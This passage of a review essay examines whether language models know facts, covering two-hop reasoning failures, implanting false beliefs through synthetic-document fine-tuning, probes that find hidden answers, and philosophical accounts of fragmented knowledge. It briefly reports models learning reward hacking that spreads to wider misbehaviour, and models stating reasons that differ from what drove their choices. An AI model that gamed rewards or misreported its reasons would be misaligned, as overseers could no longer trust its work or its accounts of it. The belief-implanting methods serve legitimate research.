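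In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure of this failure called the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers both component questions correctly. If a model knows both facts for 60 out of 100 questions and gets 24 of those wrong, its gap is 40 per cent. The other 40 questions are excluded because the model lacks at least one of the facts it needs to combine. Press and colleagues found the gap in GPT-3 models, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports it in newer ones.

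A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. Yoko Ono is a famous spouse, so a model might name her whichever song the question mentions. Biran and colleagues therefore also tested fragments such as "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped a question if either fragment produced the answer. This removes many lucky guesses, but a model could still answer without combining the facts if it had read a text that called Ono the wife of the man who sang "Imagine".

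### Finding the first answer in time

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which works on the results of the layers before it. If the model has to answer at once, it gets one pass through the layers before it starts its answer. To name the wife of the singer of "Imagine", the model has to identify the singer as Lennon in some layer, and only the layers after that one can use his identity to look up his wife. If the fact about his marriage is stored only in earlier layers, the model identifies Lennon too late to use it. The problem doesn't arise when the question names Lennon, because the model doesn't have to identify him first.

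Biran and colleagues looked for this sequence in six models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. They copied the internal state at the word "Imagine" after each layer and inserted it into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe whatever it is given. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, the state must have carried information about him. They found the bridge in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer usually appeared later, at the last word of the question.

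In the 32-layer version of Llama 3, the bridge appeared just as often when the model got the question wrong as when it got it right. But on average it first appeared around layer 12 in the failures and layer 9 in the successes. Four of the six models showed such a delay, though it was tiny in one of them. In the other two models, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

The researchers then took an internal state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This let the model use its early layers again without adding any facts. It then correctly answered between 32 and 66 per cent of the questions it had failed, depending on which model they tested and which word's state they moved. They counted a question as correct if any pair of layers worked, so some of the successes may have been luck, and nobody would know in advance which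 pair to choose. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models generally work through the hops in the order of their layers.

A model may also find the bridge in time but be unable to use it. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented facts, so they knew which facts each model had seen in combination. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. The models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions. If it had only appeared on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued. Whether the first fact had appeared in other two-hop questions mattered much less.

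Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn in training. When a model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into a word. For a two-hop question, the upper layers have to do the second lookup, but they haven't been trained to look up facts that always appeared alone. When the researchers trained the upper layers to do this, the models improved greatly on the questions they had failed. A model that passed each text through the same layers twice also learned to answer them.

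An access table for the original models would need separate rows for a name given in the prompt and a name the model has worked out internally, because the same fact about a person is available in the first case but not the second.

### Facts learned apart and together

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 pairs of facts to rule out remembered answers. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on these facts, with thirty wordings of every question and answer. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts.

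The models learned the separate facts, and they answered most of the combined questions about the 243 pairs when they could write out the steps first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers could check the probabilities in two of the models, and there, as with the reversal curse, the correct city was about as likely as a city taken from another question.

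Balesni and colleagues doubted that the order of the layers could be the only cause. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50 per cent. They tested the idea anyway by training the first facts into the lower layers of a Llama 3 model and the second facts into higher ones, but this didn't help. They also trained the model to represent Hay internally while it processed a question about Russ's spouse. That didn't help either, because the model did not learn to do the same for new questions.

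They suggest instead that a model represents Hay one way when it is about to answer "Hay" and another way when it is looking up a fact about Hay. The later results of Zhang and colleagues fit this suggestion. The second facts in the 243 pairs had only ever appeared alone, and the small models also failed under that condition.

Writing out its reasoning lets a model avoid this difficulty. Once the model has written "Russ is married to Hay", the name is part of the text, and the model starts again from its first layer with only Hay's birthplace left to recall. This requires no new facts and no new ability to combine them internally.

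When the two facts in each pair always appeared in the same training document, the Llama model answered some of the combined questions correctly even when it had to answer at once. It may not have combined the facts, though, because training could have linked "Russ" and "Showing" directly when they occurred in the same document. The model also answered some questions correctly without fine-tuning when the researchers put the facts in its prompt among ten other pairs.

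The clearest successes came from pairing an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught the model that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked about Scala's creator without naming the language. No earlier text could have contained the answer. The model recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. It answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly, or a little under a third of those for which it probably had both facts.

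Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and did not settle on an explanation. The work of Zhang and colleagues suggests one. People write about Scala in many contexts, so the model may have had practice using facts about it as a second step, which it did not have with facts about Hay.

### Inferring a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models combined information from thousands of separate training examples. The researchers invented labels such as "City 50337" for five real cities, including Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these cities and other places. None of the examples included the real name of a labelled city. When asked afterwards, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average.

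A model that guessed "Paris" every time would sometimes be right, so the researchers also checked how often the models gave each city's name in reply to the wrong label. The models consistently gave the name more often in reply to the correct label. The researchers used only known places at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a model could not identify Paris by its closeness to Brussels. They also added small errors to the distances so that the numbers would not match figures the model had already read.

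Training rewarded connecting the facts about City 50337 but not those about Russ and Hay, so the two results need not conflict. A model that treats City 50337 as Paris can predict its distance from Sydney, Lima and everywhere else using geography it has already learned, so each new example pushes the model towards treating the city as Paris. But a model that has learned the sentences about Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace can predict both perfectly without connecting them.

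The model also seems to have made the connection during training, not when it was asked the question. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt without letting it reason in writing. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which models use facts in the prompt more easily than facts in their weights. GPT-4 did better with examples in the prompt in preliminary tests, so GPT-3.5's limitations may partly explain the failure.

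On two-hop questions, the two studies largely agree. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could also pick out a typical food of the hidden city's country, giving the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. Here it combined something it had just learned with something it already knew, as the Llama model did with Nadia and Scala. Combining two newly learned things was harder. In another experiment, the model learned simple arithmetic functions from example inputs and outputs. When it had to apply one function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, although its training had included such combinations of other functions.

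### How far the failure has shrunk

Balesni and colleagues saw signs that larger models lose less accuracy when they must immediately answer questions about real people and things. More recent large models answer many two-step questions correctly under this constraint. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report 61 per cent accuracy for DeepSeek V3 and 69 per cent for Kimi K2 on questions such as which letter ends the name of an Indian state's capital. These are overall scores, not compositionality gaps, so some errors may come from the models not knowing the capital.

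*Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can "reliably track data" through five or six steps without written reasoning. Their failure to combine facts is therefore no longer general. How often they still fail to combine stored facts depends on which facts a test uses and how the models learned them, so these scores don't give a single rate of improvement.

Smaller models still fail to combine facts in controlled experiments. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) extends Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies by giving each person friends and enemies. A model that answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts got almost none of the two-hop questions right, which require combining two facts. Adding training texts that combined the facts about some people helped the model answer new questions about those people, but not about anyone else.

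Ordinary tests can exaggerate the problem, because a model that answers a component question correctly once may not do so the next time. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a combined question only if the model gave each fact consistently across several wordings and answered every component question correctly. Their simplest combined questions required two dates, as in "Which came first, the telephone or flight?"

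Three models with similar knowledge of the separate facts got very different results. Qwen3-8B missed none of 17 questions, Qwen2.5-7B missed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 missed 9 of 19, about as many as it would have by guessing between the two events. After the initial training on text, Qwen3 had practised on problems with answers that could be checked, while DeepHermes-3 had learned to imitate examples of written reasoning. The samples are too small to say exactly how much this difference in training matters, and the models differed in other ways too. In a more controlled comparison that gave two copies of one model the same data, practice with checked answers again worked better than imitation.

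All of the models did much worse with more facts. With six facts, each failed on at least two thirds of the questions that counted. Written reasoning corrected 70 to 75 per cent of the failures, so the models could usually connect the facts when they could reason in writing.

### When both facts are in the prompt

Fragmentation is a natural explanation for some of these failures. If "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" belong to different fragments, closure within each fragment doesn't require the model to believe that Russ's spouse was born in Showing.

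But some models fail even when the prompt contains all the facts. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts with invented facts about families, positions and quantities. It answered every component question correctly in 36 cases, but got the combined question wrong in 32 of them. Some of these errors may have been answers in the wrong format, but the model plainly had access to the separate facts.

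In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu found a similar weakness. The prompts gave the birth years of three people and stated that each person in a second group of three was born in the same year as someone in the first. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion words and pieces of words, were right about 50 per cent of the time at best, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when Allen-Zhu added unrelated text to the prompt.

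The models have the facts available at the same time and in the same condition, as Schwarz's bad chess player has the rules and the position. But they lack a reliable way of using one fact to find the next. Dividing their information into smaller fragments would therefore not explain why they fail to combine the facts.

### Connections that nobody asks for

A two-hop question specifies which facts to connect. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model must identify the spouse and then the spouse's birthplace. When the model reasons in writing, it can take these steps from the question. Many everyday requests don't specify which facts to connect.

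Suppose someone asks a model to plan a long weekend in Paris, and the plan includes a visit to the Louvre on Tuesday, when the museum is closed. If asked which day the Louvre closes, the model answers correctly. It may have failed to use that fact only because it had to produce the plan immediately. If so, letting it reason first should lead it to move the visit to another day, even if no one mentions opening times.

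But the model might write a page of reasoning about restaurants and train tickets without considering whether the museum is open. More room to reason would not help in that case. If the model corrects the plan as soon as the user says "Check the opening days", it can connect the two facts but needs to be told what to check, like the people who solved the tumour problem only after a hint. Two-hop test questions already indicate what to look up, so a model could have no compositionality gap and still make this mistake.

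If the model wrote down that the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays and that the visit is on a Tuesday, but still left the plan unchanged, neither more room to reason nor a reminder would fix the problem. The model would have both facts in its text and be unable to draw the conclusion, at least in a task of this kind. Written reasoning didn't fix about a quarter of the failures in Yu and colleagues' tests. Some of those may be cases like this, although a model can also reach a wrong answer because it misremembers a date while reasoning.

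## Implanted facts and answers a model represents but does not give

Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, will say so when asked, and will also set the oven too high, copy the temperature into recipes and argue with a friend who recommends 350°F. Researchers can train a language model to state the same false claim, then test whether the model uses it as widely. They have also looked for the opposite case, in which a model's internal activity contains a correct answer that the model does not give.

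### Editing one fact at a time

A model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that a viper has a brain. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) tested models with about 100 million weights for this kind of consistency. The models answered different wordings of a question consistently less than 70 per cent of the time, and were only sometimes consistent about what followed from their answers. When the researchers changed one answer and checked which others changed with it, many of the connections made no sense.

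Knowledge editing methods aim to change a single fact in a model's weights. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether such an edit also changes the facts that depend on it. For example, if an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should also change its answer about the country he lives in. Even among edits that worked when the model was asked for the new fact directly, average accuracy on the related questions was only 38 to 66 per cent. Edited models usually gave the new fact when a question used another name for the same person, but they had more trouble combining it with a second fact.

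When the model failed, it usually gave a new wrong answer, wrote something unrelated or said that the answer was unknown, rather than returning to the old fact. Leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, worked better. With one Llama model, this beat a leading editing method by an average of 29 percentage points.

### Documents from a false world

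In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant whole stories instead of single sentences. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote a description of a world in which the claim was true, with background and consequences. A language model then turned this description into news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

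The claims varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted recent news or were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

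Slocum and colleagues compared document fine-tuning with AlphaEdit, which edits the weights one statement at a time, and with a prompt asserting the claim. The prompt was the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible.

To test whether the models applied the cake claim in related tasks, they asked them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The last two requests did not mention baking temperatures, but the claim was relevant to both because a hotter oven is more dangerous and may wear out sooner. Prompted models and models fine-tuned on documents generally used the implanted claims in such tasks, although less so when the claims were wildly implausible. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without its consequences.

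The variety of the documents mattered, as it did with Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. On direct questions, training on paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as training on varied documents, but it worked much less well on related tasks. Making the documents seem more authoritative, by mentioning well-known people and institutions rather than fictional ones or none, made no clear difference to how well models adopted the claims.

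### Arguing with the model

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the claims. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models fine-tuned on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model with details from the invented world.

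More written reasoning made little difference. A version of Qwen3 trained on the cake claim recalled that 350°F was common advice, compared it with 450°F and still chose 450°F. Across the claims tested, models switched positions partway through their reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases.

This persistence is partly a weakness. The warning about false training was accurate, and a person who learned that someone had planted a false belief in them would have good reason to check it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may keep implanted claims because their training has not taught them to question what they believe.

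The model trained on the false cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like Lewis in Princeton, the model relied on different information in different situations. An access table for it would list the cube law under problem solving, and the correct law, or at least doubt about the cube law, under criticism.

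The model may instead have been playing a role when it solved the problems. To test this, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that the false claims were true. It did well on direct questions but, unlike the fine-tuned models, badly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. This counts against simple pretence. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that role-play and sensitivity to context remain a problem with implanted beliefs, because checking whether a model holds one is as hard as checking whether it holds any other belief.

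Researchers have also tried to make models treat claims in a prompt more like claims trained into their weights. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that match whatever facts its prompt asserts. This works better than a prompt alone, but the model still gives up the resulting beliefs when someone argues against them over several turns.

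### Looking for implanted facts inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe to tell true statements from false using general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. It usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, whether the claim came from documents or from a prompt. The prompted models passed this test even though they often abandoned the claims in an argument.

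In a stricter test, researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics without implanted claims. They trained probes on all but one topic and tested them on the one left out. The true implanted claims made it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents. The probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all of those about events after the original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

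A detectable difference doesn't show that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one of the probes partly relied on how normal a statement seemed. A person might likewise remember that a fact was surprising and still believe it.

### Answers that stay inside

When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Google's Gemma 2 9B was most likely to answer "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model still contained the right answer. They scored each possible answer by the probability that the model would write it, the probability that the model would call it true when asked, and the output of a probe that read the model's internal activity.

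| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The researchers measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs when the score was the model's chance of writing the answer, in five when it was the model's judgement of whether the answer was true, and in all eight when it came from the probe.

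They repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with up to 1,000 sampled answers per question. On average, the probe scored 40 per cent higher than the best output-based method. This gap is relative, so if the output-based method ranked 50 per cent of pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70 per cent correctly. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for a Llama model.

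For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once the researchers added it to the list. These results come from three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, tested with one wording per question, so they don't measure the gap in today's largest models.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe is trained too, so it may learn to recognise correct answers by features that have little to do with knowledge. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four answers to each of 39 questions and was right 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a method that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had been cut off, was right 35 times.

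Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing short answers to the same question and testing the probe on facts left out of its training data. As another check, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own activity with probes on another model's activity. On factual questions that some models answered correctly and others did not, the probe on the model's own activity better predicted whether that model was right. It had no such advantage in mathematics. This suggests that probes can detect something specific to the model on factual tasks, although the evidence is only correlational.

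*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most supposedly hidden knowledge is visible in a model's outputs. When a model had to say whether an answer was valid, the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid answers above invalid ones very well. A probe improved the ranking by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion weights but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models often gave the wrong verdict despite ranking the answers well, because the cutoff between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

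This objection doesn't fully explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues included the model's own judgements of truth in their output measures and the probe still did better. Recalling an obscure manufacturer may also differ from checking whether an answer is valid. But the objection shows that a model's first answer is a poor measure of the information its outputs contain.

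Millière and Buckner caution that even when a probe detects real information, the model may not use it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the model's choice, both from the same internal activity. Their predictions often differed. The first probe was right more often than the model, so the model did not use some of the information the probe detected.

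In *Inside-Out*, letting a probe choose among a model's answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, and to 32 per cent when the researchers added missing correct answers to the list. Because the probe did the choosing, this doesn't show that the model can use the information. Jang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals is better evidence, because they changed the model's answers by inserting a state taken from the same model, so they did not supply the capital from outside. Shifting the faulty threshold for "yes" and "no" also repaired the models' verdicts, which shows that the ranking was already usable.

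Written reasoning can have a similar effect without direct changes to the model's activity. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning let models give correct answers that they practically never reached without it, even in many attempts.

### The reasons models give for their choices

A model can also give one reason for a choice when something else mostly determined it. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs described as low, medium or high in efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment). The models then said which attribute had mattered most. In other problems, they chose between policies or pieces of software.

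From each model's choices on 400 problems, the researchers estimated how much importance it gave to each attribute. They used a standard statistical model:

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Here each d is the number of levels by which A is ahead of B on one attribute, each b is the importance of that attribute, and b₀ is any general preference for the option labelled A. As an invented example, suppose that b₀ is 0 and that efficacy has an importance of 2, safety 1.5 and durability 1. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on safety and two levels worse on durability, and the drugs are equal on adherence. The contributions are 2, 3 and −2, which add up to 3 and give about a 95 per cent chance of choosing A. Safety is the driver of this choice because it contributes most, even though efficacy is more important in general.

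On new problems, the statistical model predicted 80.4 per cent of choices, but the attribute the language model named matched the driver only 61 per cent of the time. These figures exaggerate the difference because, when the statistical model predicts the wrong choice, its driver favours the option the language model rejected, so the named attribute is unlikely to match. If it never matched in those cases, the match rate among correctly predicted choices would be about 76 per cent.

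Some of the remaining mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. In a separate analysis based on the models' actual choices, the named attribute differed from the driver in 42 per cent of cases when the top two contributions were closest, and in 11 per cent when they were furthest apart. The models also did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models named the replacement in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

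Freedman and Toni then took 314 cases where the named attribute and the driver differed, and removed one or the other from the problem. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the named attribute. The driver usually had more influence, but the named attribute also had some. The researchers conclude that the models have at most a weak form of belief, limited to these artificial decisions.

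Models can sometimes describe their priorities better than this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on choices that followed randomly generated priorities, without stating them. The priorities the models reported had a correlation of about 0.5 with those behind their choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), training GPT-4o to give such reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 on choices whose priorities the researchers had not set. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that an accurate report may come from a stored fact about the model's preferences, not from access to the decision as it happens. If so, the model's report and its choice could draw on separate information.

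### Four measures of belief

The questions about ovens and bakery budgets measure how far a claim spreads across tasks, that is, how many rows of an access table it appears in. Debates and requests for criticism measure the claim's resistance to challenge. This is a less direct sign of belief, since someone who gives up a claim after hearing good evidence may have believed it before. Probes measure whether information is present internally, which an access table leaves out because it lists only information available for some purpose. Removing an attribute from a decision measures what controls the choice, whatever reason the model gives.

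None of these measures covers whether a belief affects what a model learns later. Some models learn reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked, and this can lead to wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) implanted a belief about reward hacking in a model and checked it with tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The belief did not prevent the wider misbehaviour when the model later learned to reward hack.

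## Does a model that uses a fact only in some contexts know it?

Jack can take a letter to Beatrice Ogden in flat 23-H, but he can't give her name when someone asks who lives there. An access table lists what he can do in each situation, but it doesn't settle whether he knows his neighbour's name. For that, we need a rule for judging whether someone knows a fact from their pattern of successes and failures. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, and the choice matters even more for language models, whose performance can vary more between situations than Jack's.

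### One fragment is enough

Under the any-fragment rule, Jack knows the name because he can use it to deliver letters. David Lewis had used this rule for his beliefs about Princeton, and he extended it to knowledge, with some hesitation, in *Elusive knowledge* (1996).

In that paper, a person knows a proposition if their evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except for possibilities that the people discussing the matter are properly ignoring. Evidence here means perception and memory. Suppose Lewis looks round his study and doesn't see his cat, Possum. In many conversations we can truly say he knows that Possum isn't there, even if he hasn't checked the desk drawers, because nobody is thinking about the drawers. If someone suggests that Possum is shut in one, we are no longer ignoring that possibility, so we can't truly say that he knows. In the same way, if a sceptic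 describes a demon that deceives handless people into believing they have hands, it can stop being true to say that we know we have hands. Lewis thought this explained why sceptical arguments are hard to resist, even though we know a great deal in daily life.

On this definition, knowledge obeys closure so, for example, someone who knows P and knows Q also knows "P and Q". If their evidence rules out every relevant possibility in which P is false and every one in which Q is false, no relevant possibility remains in which "P and Q" is false. But people can know two premises and fail to put them together, and Lewis didn't want to defend his theory by saying it described only ideally rational people. He suggested applying the definition to each of a person's compartments (his word here for fragments) as if each were a separate person.

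Lewis imagined two philosophers walking in the bush and discussing far-fetched ways they might be wrong about everything. The compartment that handles the conversation attends to these possibilities and loses its knowledge. The compartment that handles navigation ignores them, so it still knows where the walkers are. Lewis didn't much like the question of what a whole walker knows, but he supposed the best answer was whatever any one compartment knows. Elga and Rayo quote a passage in which Stalnaker relies on the same rule for belief.

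The rule matches the distinction between a lapse and ignorance. Egan's friend in the power cut needed only a reminder, and so did the small model that had stored the capitals of invented countries but couldn't give them when the wording was unfamiliar. Saying that neither knew the relevant facts would group them with people and models that had never learned those facts.

### The walker who is not a brain in a vat

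Spectre (2018) argues in *Compartmentalized Knowledge* that the any-fragment rule contradicts the rest of Lewis's theory. Suppose one of the walkers says, "I don't know that I'm not a brain in a vat", a bodiless brain that a machine supplies with false experiences. On Lewis's theory the statement should be true, because the walker is attending to that possibility and has no evidence that rules it out. But the navigating compartment knows that the walker is walking through the bush. Anyone walking through the bush has legs and so is not a bodiless brain. Closure holds within the compartment, so the compartment knows that the walker is not a brain in a vat. By the any-fragment rule the walker knows it too, so the statement is false.

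Spectre gives another example, in which he is thinking about scepticism while a different compartment contains the fact that he has to drive to school later to collect his children. He then knows that he has hands, children and a car, but not that Paris is in France, unless some further compartment contains that as well. So what he knows while thinking about scepticism would depend on unrelated plans, such as whether he has to collect his children that day.

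Lewis could have said instead that a person knows only what all their compartments know. The walker's remark would then be true, but someone who knew P in one compartment and Q in another would know neither, so Lewis could no longer explain how a person can know both without knowing them together. Another option is to attribute knowledge only to particular compartments. People say "as a scientist, I believe" or "as a judge, I think", but Spectre points out that they rarely talk about knowledge this way, except to mention some special evidence or expertise. He doubts this option would serve Lewis's purpose but doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

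The contradiction depends on Lewis's claim that thinking about a possibility can destroy knowledge. Someone who rejects that claim can still use the any-fragment rule to decide whether Jack knows a name. Spectre proposes weakening closure within compartments, but he finds that even then a person can have good reasons for thinking that they don't know something and be wrong, because they know it in another compartment. Researchers who test models face a similar problem. Under the any-fragment rule, one real success shows that a model knows a fact, but no number of failures shows that it doesn't, because a different prompt might succeed.

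### Enough of the behaviour

Elga and Rayo reject the any-fragment rule for belief, though they find it tempting. They prefer an idea from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who associates each belief with a cluster of dispositions to act and react in ways that ordinary people consider typical of someone who has it. Under the enough-dispositions rule, a person has a belief if their access table predicts enough of these dispositions. Elga and Rayo offer the rule only as a useful guide because they think the relation between access tables and beliefs is too messy for any simple principle to capture.

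Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, who has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that the races are equally intelligent. Yet most of her spontaneous reactions are racist. When she helps to choose an office manager, the Black applicants don't seem to her the most capable, even if they are. Under the any-fragment rule, Juliet believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not. Schwitzgebel says she is in between believing and not believing that they are. This is different from being unsure, because Juliet argues her case without hesitation.

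The two rules also give different answers about physical skills. Elga and Rayo ask whether your usual way of tying your shoes involves looping the lace around your right thumb. Some people can answer only by going through the movements, in reality or in imagination. The information guides their hands every morning, so the any-fragment rule implies that they knew the answer all along. But we expect someone who believes a claim to be able to say whether it is true, and these people can't until they go through the movements. Elga and Rayo suggest that knowing how to do something may differ from knowing that something is so in the kind of action the information is available for.

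Nobody can say how much of the expected behaviour is enough to count as believing a fact. For models, it is also unclear which behaviour should count, because our expectations come from dealing with other people. We expect anyone who knows the name of a man's mother to be able to name her son, so we treat a model's failure on the reversed question as strong evidence that it doesn't believe the fact. If this failure is normal for models, it might be better to change our expectations than to deny that the model believes the fact.

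### Predicting many answers from one belief

A single body of belief may fit some models well. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models cases of three kinds: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. There were 500 cases of each kind and 16 prompts for each case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, which might be a bet. The researchers used a model's answers to some of the prompts to infer a single degree of belief, z, and then used z to predict its other answers. For yes-or-no decisions they used this formula:

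log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of z

Here a is how readily the model answers yes to that prompt, and b is how strongly its answer depends on its belief. Suppose a is 0 and z is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If b is 2, the odds of a yes are 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If b is 0.5, they are 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent.

For highly capable models, these predictions ordered the answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

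These results count against dividing a capable model's beliefs into fragments without a good reason. But each prompt contained the patient's data, the game record or the experiment's description. The study therefore shows that capable models judge the same evidence consistently when asked different questions about it. It does not show that they can recall a stored fact in every context where it matters.

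Other kinds of consistency don't simply improve with size. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions on which any option could be correct to test whether models keep the same belief as the text they are working on gets longer. Size alone did not make models more consistent, although further training on code and mathematics helped. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly choose a target in a game like twenty questions and answer guesses with yes or no. The models had trouble sticking to a target they had not stated. If a model's answers fit one target at the start and another by the end, no single belief about the target explains them.

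### Knowing for a purpose

If it is hard to reach a single verdict on whether someone knows a fact, we could give a separate verdict for each purpose. On this view, Jack knows his neighbour's name for delivering letters but not for greeting her, and there is no further fact about whether he simply knows it. The main argument for this view is that the word "knows" adds nothing to our predictions of Jack's behaviour, because two people who agree on every row of his access table will predict the same behaviour even if only one of them says he knows the name.

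Lewis partly agreed with people who doubt that the word "know" has any real use in science, and he called claims to knowledge "a handy but humble approximation". He thought that what matters is which possibilities a person's evidence has ruled out, and that saying the person knows something conveys part of this quickly but sloppily.

The drawback is that nobody has a complete table. We often say that someone knows a fact because we expect them to use it in situations we haven't observed. But we can't predict whether a model will use a fact for a new purpose from a list of the purposes it has used the fact for so far, unless those purposes fall into general kinds, as they do in Jack's table.

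### Knowing without believing

Philosophers usually hold that nobody can know something without believing it. Lewis disagreed, and gave the example of a timid student who knows the right answer but has too little confidence in it to believe it. He defined knowledge in terms of evidence and possibilities, without requiring belief.

On Lewis's definition, a model might know a fact even if it shows too little of the typical behaviour to count as believing it under the enough-dispositions rule. The most likely examples are hidden answers, though these differ somewhat from the student's. We would expect the student to write down the right answer if his teacher told him to guess, but Gemma 2 gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of almost zero when asked who makes the Volvo B58. Applying Lewis's definition to a model also requires deciding what counts as its evidence. The weights might count as a kind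 of memory, but his paper discusses only people.

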